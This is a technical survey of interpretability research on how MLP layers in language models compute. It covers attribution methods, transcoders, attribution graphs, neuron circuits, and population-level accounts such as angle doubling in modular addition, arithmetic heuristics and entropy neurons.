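In both cases m has reached the cap, so the gradient is zero. Integrated gradients, an older correction, average the gradient over several points between zero and the actual activation. With a = 3 and ten steps, three of the points lie below the cap, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.9. The correction doesn't help with two neurons if each is varied separately, because the other keeps m at 1. For the same reason, ablating one neuron at a time gives an estimated effect of zero for each.

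The last row of the table treats the cap as a multiplication. Turning 3 into 1 is the same as multiplying by 1/3. With that 1/3 held fixed, the gradient is 1/3 and the attribution is 1. With two neurons the multiplier is 1/2, and each neuron gets half the credit. Arora and colleagues use this idea in relevance patching (RelP). They run the model as usual and change only the backward pass, where they replace each nonlinear step with multiplication by the constant that gives the same output on that input. For Swish, x·σ(x), the constant is σ(x). They also freeze the divisor in RMSNorm and the weights that determine how much each position attends to the others.

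Gated layers need a further correction because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but the usual rule credits 12 to each, or 24 in total, so every path through a gated layer would count double. RelP halves the gradient at these multiplications, and the attributions at each layer then add up to the total. RelP takes one backward pass, whereas the team used ten for integrated gradients. The team also describes integrated gradients as noisy in deep models.

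RelP divides credit among neurons, and as the two-neuron case shows, a neuron's share can differ from the effect of ablating it. RelP also freezes RMSNorm's divisor, so a neuron gets no credit for weakening other contributions through normalisation.

To score a connection, one puts a later neuron's activation in the place of m:

edge from s to t = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

Dividing this by aₜ gives the share of t's activation that came from s. Multiplying that share by t's own attribution gives the part of the output that flowed through the connection. If s supplied a quarter of t's activation, and t contributed 8 to the gap between two scores, the flow is 2. The gradient can include routes through neurons in between, but blocking it at the intervening MLP layers leaves only direct routes. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no edges between them, so a circuit can show only that they share sources or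 targets.

### Transcoders

An attribution holds for one input, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted connections that hold for every input. They imagine a prompt on which a feature for Polish surnames activates a feature after the next MLP layer. The attribution for that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature. The gradient between the two features passes through the layer's nonlinear neurons, so it changes with the input.

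Their solution was to train a substitute for the layer. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec·z + b_dec

where z has many more entries than x. Training makes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

as small as possible. The penalty is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, but a transcoder imitates the whole step from the layer's input to its output instead of reproducing the activations it receives. Each entry of z is a feature with an encoder vector eᵢ (a row of W_enc), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output. Leaving aside what attention carries between positions, feature i in one layer contributes

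zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

to the input of feature j in a later layer. Only the activation zᵢ(x) depends on the text. The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

Ordinary neurons in GPT-2 also have this property. Apart from normalisation, neuron i contributes aᵢ × (wᵢ·rⱼ) to the input of a later neuron j, and this contribution splits in the same way. Transcoders therefore have this advantage only over sparse autoencoders, whose features usually combine many neurons. Compared with neurons, transcoders give a sparser description but introduce some error.

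To test how much such connections reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to identify features without reading the text that activated them. One feature in GPT-2 Small's ninth layer received input from features whose weights linked them to semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that it fired on semicolons between citations in brackets, then read the text and found that they were right.

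They also compared transcoder features with neurons on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a later year. The model's second-to-last MLP layer is important for this. When they kept only a few units in that layer, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. The advantage disappeared when they included the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally and made the transcoder's performance drop sharply. Even without that feature, the transcoder didn't match the original layer.

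### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to two whole models, an 18-layer one and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. The team tested it on a set of prompts from which they had removed the easiest. With these features in place of all the MLP layers, the model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the prompts.

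That is too inaccurate to explain what the original does, so they correct the substitute for each prompt. They record the error between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. On that prompt the corrected model gives exactly the original's output, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from the tokens, earlier features and error terms. An attribution graph shows these sources and the output as nodes, and the contributions as edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

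In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin.

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nothing in the graph explains it. In one test by Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the team could not trace what had led to the refusal. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the method, describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

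The evidence that a graph is right comes from changing features in the original model, because the corrections guarantee an exact match on the prompt whether or not the graph is right. When Haiku computed 36 + 59 and the team suppressed the features for a final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got worse in later layers.

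Cross-layer features are also poorly suited to describing a single layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but it shows layer 1 doing work that later MLP layers do. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains such a chain, their graph misrepresents its mechanism.

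### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who built transcoders assumed that neurons were too tangled to trace directly. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. In those comparisons, the "neurons" were the coordinates of the MLP layer's output. Each coordinate mixes all 14,336 neurons in the layer and, unlike a neuron, has no nonlinearity of its own. When Arora and colleagues applied the same attribution method to the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Attributions to activations also varied more and had more outliers, so a few neurons could account for a larger part of the effect.

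The main test was subject-verb agreement, with four types of sentence:

| Structure | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
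| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

For each structure, they computed attributions on 300 pairs of prompts and kept the k neurons with the highest ones, counting a neuron separately at each token position. On 40 other pairs, they then set every other neuron to its average activation and measured the gap m between the scores of the two verb forms. With M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for a model with every unit ablated,

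faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the gap. They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should make the gap disappear. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly.

The team ran the same tests on features from sparse autoencoders, which had eight features for each entry in the vectors they reconstruct. Circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of features with integrated gradients, but using RelP eliminated this difference. Neurons were also competitive with features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Unlike features, neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

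Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but in their comparison they set all neurons below a chosen activation to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's group did not try its own tracing method on neurons. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect on a particular output, so an activation cutoff is a poor way to choose a circuit.

Connections proved harder to reduce than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 percent faithfulness, too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

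They also traced 50 questions about state capitals, including the one about Dallas, in the chat-tuned version of the model. For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons, and the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, among them "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoders to find in a different model. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

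This is good evidence that the 23 neurons play the roles their descriptions suggest. It is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the team selected neurons that were easy to describe and assigned no role to 234 others.

### How little of a layer a circuit covers

A circuit of 200 neurons in a model with 32 layers has an average of about six neurons per layer, out of 14,336. The 23 neurons in the Texas circuit lie in 15 layers, and no layer has more than four of them. The layer with four has two from the "state" group, one from "Texas" and one from "say a capital". Those four neurons help explain how the model found Austin, but they explain very little about how that layer works.

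The circuits are small partly because the questions are narrow. The difference between the scores for "have" and "has" leaves out everything that raises or lowers both equally, and setting the other neurons to their averages preserves what the test sentences share. On ordinary text, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token in inneratom-ai's test.

If the same neurons appeared in many circuits, a manageable number of circuits might still cover a layer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this overlap in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10 percent of neurons with the highest attributions as the circuit. They then calculated the share of each circuit's neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the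 examples. The median was 3.9 percent when they computed attributions with a form of integrated gradients and 4.5 percent with RelP. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, the medians were 88.6 and 78.4 percent.

The large components recurred because every task depends on them. Ablating another task's circuit of heads and layers did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than ablating another task's. So a circuit of whole layers reveals little about the task, but a circuit of neurons varies from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

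The circuit also depends heavily on the attribution method. When the two methods were applied to the same task, only 16 percent of the neurons in either circuit were in both. This is a more serious problem than low reuse, because a model may well use different neurons for different sums, but two largely different sets can't both be the most important neurons for the same sums. Either at least one method ranks many neurons wrongly, or many neurons matter about equally and the cutoff between them is arbitrary.

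Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* illustrates the risk of relying on a single prompt. The team trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small and selected features from one prompt about a war that began in 1711. One feature affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in 11. Overall, the features gave a less tidy picture than an earlier study of the model's neurons, which had pooled many prompts. Goodfire suggests that pooling might have removed some of the distracting features.

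### Combining circuits

Proponents can reply that circuits have parts in common, and that weights connect units in the same way on every prompt. Li and Subramani's results give this some support. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples were a small part of each circuit, but ablating them lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than ablating a random set of the same size. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a small subcircuit that tracks how much room is left before a target length. The model uses it for tasks as different as ending tweets and formatting ASCII tables, and it resembles one that other researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the study identified these uses from the outputs of attention heads, so it reveals little about any one MLP layer.

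Ameisen and colleagues tried to build a map from the weights alone. For features i and j in different layers, the weight Vᵢⱼ is the dot product of what i writes and what j reads. To filter out large weights between features that never fire on the same text, the team multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together:

Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the correction also removes connections that matter. If feature i reliably prevents feature j from activating, the two are never active together, the average of aᵢaⱼ is zero, and the connection vanishes from the map. The map also leaves out effects that pass through attention.

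The approach worked best for two-digit addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 problems and consider only the features active on them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, and most of the connections among them were interpretable. For language in general, they found the connections mostly hard to understand.

Others group units by the roles they play across many prompts. Tigges and colleagues' modes group the firings of a single neuron this way, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups different neurons. For each neuron on each prompt, *ADAG* computes how much every input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons count as similar only if both profiles match, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions end up in different groups. Grouping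 neurons only by what activates them would not separate these. On the questions about state capitals, with 64 groups, practically no pair within a group had opposite effects, compared with about 10 percent under a standard clustering method. However, the groups were not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1.

This comes closer to functional organisation than a single circuit does, since it can group a layer's neurons by their joint effect on the output. So far it covers only neurons in circuits for a few chosen tasks. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping with a language model, but on only 15 reference graphs from one model, and without using the features' layers or the connections between features. None of these projects has assembled the circuits that pass through one MLP layer and measured how much of the layer's computation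 they explain.

Even a very large collection of circuits could miss much of that work because of how researchers select neurons. In the Texas experiment, a neuron entered the circuit only if its attribution was at least 0.5 percent of the total. A thousand neurons that each contributed 0.05 percent would supply half of the output, but none would appear in the circuit.

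## The view that a layer's work is spread over many neurons that add up

Neurons that each contribute too little to be included in a circuit could still be described briefly as a group if they follow a common rule, just as the pressure in a tyre can be explained without listing the air molecules. Researchers who describe a layer as a population claim that the sum of its neurons' contributions performs an operation that none of the neurons performs. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neurons add up, which is true of every layer because the MLP formula defines the output as a sum.

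### Keys and values

The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, in which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treated each neuron as a memory cell. The neuron's input weights are a key, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and its output vector is the value it then adds to the stream. The researchers studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students read the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as passages about television shows or passages that end in the word "substitutes".

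The team also looked at the neurons' combined effect. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active. In every layer, for at least 68 percent of inputs, the token whose score the layer raised most was not the top token of any of its neurons. This can happen if, for example, one neuron adds 3 to the score of "cat" and 2 to "dog", a second adds 3 to "cow" and 2 to "dog", and a third adds 3 to "hen" and 2 to "dog". The layer then raises "dog" most, by 6, although each neuron raises another word more.

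The sum can also be harder to interpret than its terms. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, had people look for themes among the 30 tokens that a vector promotes most. In GPT-2, about 37 percent of the tokens belonged to a recognisable theme for the output vectors of single neurons, compared with 12 percent for the outputs of whole layers, leaving out themes made up of punctuation and words like "the". Strong contributions also cancelled each other. When a token reached the top of the ranking in a larger GPT-2 model and stayed there, the ten strongest neurons in the layer responsible raised its score by 1.3 on average, but the individual contributions typically ranged from −4.9 to 8.5.

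Researchers still use this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a layer as a retrieval module that computes keys from its input and aggregates the matching values. This description doesn't explain why a layer has these particular values or what their sum is for.

### A population that doubles an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues answered both questions for a small transformer trained on a single task in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). The network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and outputs their sum modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It represents each number a as a point on a circle at the angle k·a, where the frequency k is a multiple of 2π/59. Its attention layer always gives the two numbers equal weight, so the MLP layer receives the average of their points. The average of points at 20° and 60° lies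 in the direction of 40°, but the sum of the angles is 80°, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had run every possible input and confirmed that the layer does this, but they had not explained how.

Let u be the angle that the layer receives. Imagine one neuron for every phase φ around the circle, with activation ReLU(cos(u + φ)) and output weight cos(2φ). The sum of their contributions is the integral over a full circle

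F(u) = ∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ))·cos(2φ) dφ

To evaluate it, substitute θ = u + φ. The range is still a full circle, and the output weight becomes

cos(2θ − 2u) = cos 2θ·cos 2u + sin 2θ·sin 2u

The sine term contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same at θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. This leaves

F(u) = cos 2u · ∫ ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ dθ

ReLU removes everything outside the half circle from −π/2 to π/2. On that half circle, cos θ·cos 2θ equals ½(cos θ + cos 3θ). The integral of cos θ there is 2 and the integral of cos 3θ is −2/3, so the remaining integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3, and

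F(u) = (2/3)·cos 2u

A second output with weights −sin(2φ) gives (2/3)·sin 2u in the same way. Together the two outputs form a point at angle 2u. Each neuron only scales a vector with a fixed direction, so no single neuron doubles the angle. The sum rotates because different neurons fire as u changes.

The two-neuron absolute value appears here many times. Neurons with phases φ and φ + π have opposite inputs, so they never fire together. They have the same output weight, because doubling φ + π gives 2φ plus a full turn. Their outputs sum to |cos(u + φ)| times that weight. Taking the absolute value of a cosine makes it repeat twice per turn instead of once, which produces the doubled angle.

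A real layer has a finite number of neurons, so its sum approximates the integral. With eight evenly spaced phases, the approximation is the sum of the eight contributions multiplied by the spacing, π/4. At u = 0, three neurons fire, with phases 0°, 45° and −45°. The last two have an output weight of cos 90° = 0, so the total is 1 × π/4, or 0.785, compared with an exact value of 0.667.

| Angle u | Exact, (2/3)·cos 2u | 8 neurons | 16 neurons |
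|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.693 |
| 22.5° | 0.471 | 0.425 | 0.490 |
| 45° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | −0.667 | −0.785 | −0.693 |

Doubling the number of neurons reduces the error at u = 0 from 18 to 4 percent. Adding neurons to this layer makes the result more precise without making the description longer.

### What the trained network does

The trained network has 512 neurons and uses four main frequencies. In most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the input and more than 98 percent of the variation in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, as the integral requires. The phases cover the circle, though less evenly than in the table. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, close to what random scattering would produce. The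 neurons' sizes act as the widths of the rectangles in the approximation.

Describing one neuron by listing its response to each of the 59 numbers and its effect on the score of each of the 59 possible answers would take 118 entries. The formula replaces them with a frequency, a phase and a size. It also explains why the layer needs neurons with many different phases, which would look like a coincidence in a list of 512 separate descriptions.

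When Yip and colleagues ran every input, the network's sums differed from the integral by 3 to 5 percent of its typical size. They also derived an upper limit on the error from the weights alone. The curve being integrated never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance to its neuron's phase. Calculating the limit takes time proportional to the number of neurons, but it guarantees only that the error is below 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. The limit is more than ten times the true error because it doesn't account for errors cancelling. The sum is too large where phases are crowded and too small where they are sparse, so these errors partly cancel, but the team knows of no quick way to calculate by how much.

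The integral also leaves out a weak second frequency, usually twice the main one, that most neurons have. It therefore predicts a weakness when the points for the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is zero and there is no angle to double. A formula for the scores that includes this weakness accounted for 86 percent of their variance, while one without it accounted for 98 percent. The network does better than the integral predicts because the second frequency helps most where the main one vanishes. The second frequency is a small part of any one neuron, but it follows the same pattern in nearly all of them, so its contributions add up.

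The team trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Among these 100, the errors of the integral were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the frequencies. The mechanism is common in networks of this design, though not universal. The design is also unusually favourable because attention is constant and the network has a single task, so the MLP layer has only one thing to compute.

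### Greater-than in GPT-2

Language models learn many tasks at once, and the evidence about populations of neurons in them is less exact. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". On average, the model gave two-digit endings above the starting year's 82 percentage points more total probability than the other endings. The team traced most of this preference to the last few MLP layers, then examined the neurons of the second-to-last MLP layer one at a time. They replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the scores with the one it makes when the sentence starts in a year ending in 01.

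Most neurons made almost no difference. The important ones raised the scores of some endings and lowered those of others, but none of them computed "greater than". In a table of scores with a row for each starting year and a column for each ending, a neuron's contribution to every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers, because its output vector is fixed. In a greater-than table, the boundary between low and high scores moves one column to the right in each new row. No single neuron can reproduce this pattern, but a sum of several can approximate it. For a table of 100 years, ten well-chosen contributions could in principle leave only about 2 percent of the squared total unexplained. In GPT-2, the ten most important neurons added up to an imperfect version of greater-than, and including more neurons made the boundary sharper.

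Hanna and colleagues found no formula that predicts one neuron's contribution from another's, as the phase does in modular addition. They found that the model's internal representations of the years lie in order along a curve, which could support such a formula, but removing the dimensions that carried this order hardly changed the model's performance. They concede that the layers might work like a lookup table that stores each year's valid endings.

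The account predicts some of the model's mistakes. For "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY stands for two digits, the model should choose a number smaller than YY. It chooses a larger one, using the same components as when a larger number is correct. A list of only the neurons and the years they promote would not have suggested this test.

### A bag of heuristics

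*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied all four basic operations in four larger models, including Llama 3 8B. The researchers used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and measured each neuron's importance by replacing its activation with its activation on a different problem. In the later half of Llama's layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation.

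Many of the neurons follow a simple pattern. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those results. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as whether it is even. Together, a few such neurons can single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one neuron raises every result from 150 to 180, another every result from 140 to 160, and a third every result that ends in 8. The only result that all three raise is 158.

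The team wrote several types of rule by hand and assigned a neuron to a rule if the two agreed on at least 60 percent of the relevant prompts. This classified 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. To test the rules, they ablated all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They also ablated, for each problem, only neurons whose rules should apply to it. This lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons whose rules should not apply. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier ablations of arithmetic neurons ruined arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact.

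These results show that the labels contain information about when each neuron matters. It is less clear whether the labels together explain the answers. If they did, they should help predict which problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers and counted the neurons whose rules applied. The incorrect answers had more of them, although one would expect fewer if wrong answers came from a shortage of heuristics. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly higher in the correct cases, but the team calculated this total from the neurons' actual activations and output weights, so the difference came from measurements of the model rather than from the labels.

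The bag of heuristics is still a parts list with an instruction to add. Its entries are much shorter than the weights, and the instruction is right, but it has no rule for which heuristics the model should have, how strong each should be, or when their sum will be too weak. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that people chose the categories, so the model's own divisions may be different.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes a stricter way to test such accounts. The study derives several candidate explanations from the task, including the correct rule for comparing two quantities, before examining the model's internals. It then measures how well each candidate predicts the model's answers and the effects of interventions. A heuristic account passes only if it predicts these better than the other candidates do, whereas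 a classification of neurons can reach 91 percent without ruling out any other explanation.

### Heuristics that belong to a larger pattern

Two neurons can look like unrelated heuristics when nobody has found the pattern they belong to. A neuron in the modular addition network would look like an isolated heuristic to someone who plotted its activations for only a few sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that something similar happens in Llama 3 8B. It found that many neurons that deal with the units, tens or hundreds of a result have the kinds of patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe. It proposes that heuristic neurons may be pieces of a digit-by-digit procedure, but bases this on a small qualitative sample.

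In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide much stronger evidence from one layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to add numbers and to answer questions like "what month is six months after August?". To locate the answer inside the model, they trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that copying the stream's content along those directions from one prompt to another changed the model's answer as predicted. At the last token, the answer first appeared after layer 18. They then selected the 28 of that layer's 14,336 neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the space spanned by these directions.

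Ablating the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86 percent. The same neurons handle months, weekdays and hours. In a question about months, for example, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When the team copied the relevant content from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected number in more than 60 percent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are counted as correct.

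The 28 neurons fall into groups that fire periodically as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to a plane in which the sum corresponds to an angle. With a period of 10, 14 and 24 have the same angle. The output vectors of the neurons in a group point in different directions, and the neurons' activations scale these vectors so that their total points at the correct angle. On "four hours after 18:00", the period-10 group points to 2, the last digit of 22. In this layer, a neuron that fires when the sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5 is part of a group that represents the remainder as an angle, although it looks like a separate heuristic when studied alone.

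The period-2 group has only two neurons, one for odd and one for even results. Ablating both moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The group therefore helps separate the right answer from nearby numbers, which the groups with longer periods distinguish less well. The two output vectors are almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.997, but one neuron's activation is always negative, so the neurons push in opposite directions. Someone who compared only the vectors would wrongly conclude that the neurons do the same thing.

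Feucht and colleagues also show that for months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 gated neurons read mostly one number through the gate weights and the other through the input weights, and multiply the results. In the modular addition network, by contrast, attention mixes the numbers first. But most of the drop from 95 to 86 percent occurs when both numbers are large, which suggests that the selection missed neurons with long periods. The team also had to exaggerate the periodic directions tenfold to steer the model to a chosen sum, so these directions may be only part of what later layers use. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that periodic features are one part of a broader mechanism, and the study of a single layer doing addition does not refute this.

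### Neurons that rescale the rest

The examples so far treat each neuron's effect on the scores as a separate amount to add, but this doesn't describe some neurons in a model's last MLP layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output vectors but hardly change any token's score directly. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors would probably have shrunk if they were useless.

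The matrix that converts the residual stream to token scores maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. Their output has almost no direct effect on the scores, but through the final LayerNorm it shrinks everything else in the stream, which shrinks the scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, for example, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 73 and 27 percent, so the first token is still more likely, but the model is less confident. The neurons are named after entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

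To test the mechanism, the team set each neuron to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The team found entropy neurons in five model families, including in models as large as LLaMA 2 7B. They also found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower every token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from a guess based only on how common each token is.

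An entropy neuron's output is added to the residual stream like any other neuron's, but its effect on the model's output depends on what the other neurons add. If their contributions did not distinguish two tokens, rescaling the stream would not change the tokens' relative probabilities. A population account of a last layer must therefore include at least two steps, summing the contributions and dividing the sum by its size.

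### Looking for groups

In modular addition and in Llama's layer 18, researchers knew the task before they looked for the neurons. Others search for groups of neurons first. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) ablated the neurons in the last MLP layers of several Pythia and GPT-2 models one at a time and ranked them by how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1 percent of the neurons had effects well above the smooth curve that the next neurons in the ranking followed. They found no such group for common tokens.

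To test whether these rare-token neurons act together, the team counted how many independent patterns of activation were needed to account for 95 percent of the group's variation, relative to the number of neurons. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random groups of the same size, so the rare-token neurons are somewhat more coordinated. To find out whether they form separate modules, the team linked neurons by how much knowing one neuron's activation helps predict another's. They then computed modularity, which is high when a network splits into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

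| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 774M | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Only the difference for Pythia 2.8B was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are distributed rather than modular. The table doesn't support this conclusion well, because the score was higher for rare-token neurons in all five models, and more than twice as high in the first two. If either direction were equally likely, rare-token neurons would score higher in all five about 3 percent of the time. The result is compatible with weak modules that the tests were too small to confirm. The comparison with random neurons is also loose, since influential neurons may be more active than average, which alone could raise both measures.

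Researchers can also divide up neurons without choosing a type of token, by grouping those with similar input weights or those that fire on the same text. Both methods can miss neurons that work together. In the network that doubles angles, for example, two neurons with opposite phases have opposite input weights and never fire together, but they write the same thing and together compute an absolute value.

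In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) look instead for coalitions, groups of neurons for which the effect of ablating them together differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. Since an MLP layer only adds its neurons' outputs, this difference must arise in the later computation that uses the sum. Which neurons form a coalition therefore depends on which later effect one measures.

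Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe the largest search so far in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attributions for the model's top prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then divided the resulting network into communities with a standard algorithm. They tested the communities on ten million new passages. A community passed if ablating it substantially changed the prediction and ablating almost everything else in the same layers left the prediction nearly unchanged.

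One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The team measured changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are important on most text, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave 0.053. On a smaller sample, with the rest of those layers still ablated, the team then tried every combination of the six:

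| Neurons removed from the community | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| These two and one more | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". It is a simpler kind of cooperation than doubling an angle, because the neurons all push towards the same result. A parts list noting that the entries overlap would describe such a group almost completely. Not every community is redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

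Communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the new passages, compared with about 3 percent for shuffled groups. The team had found the communities on other text, so this is predictive success. The unexplained passages may involve groups that the search missed because it looked only at the final token and at five neurons per layer, or computations that need far more neurons than the limit of 128 per community.

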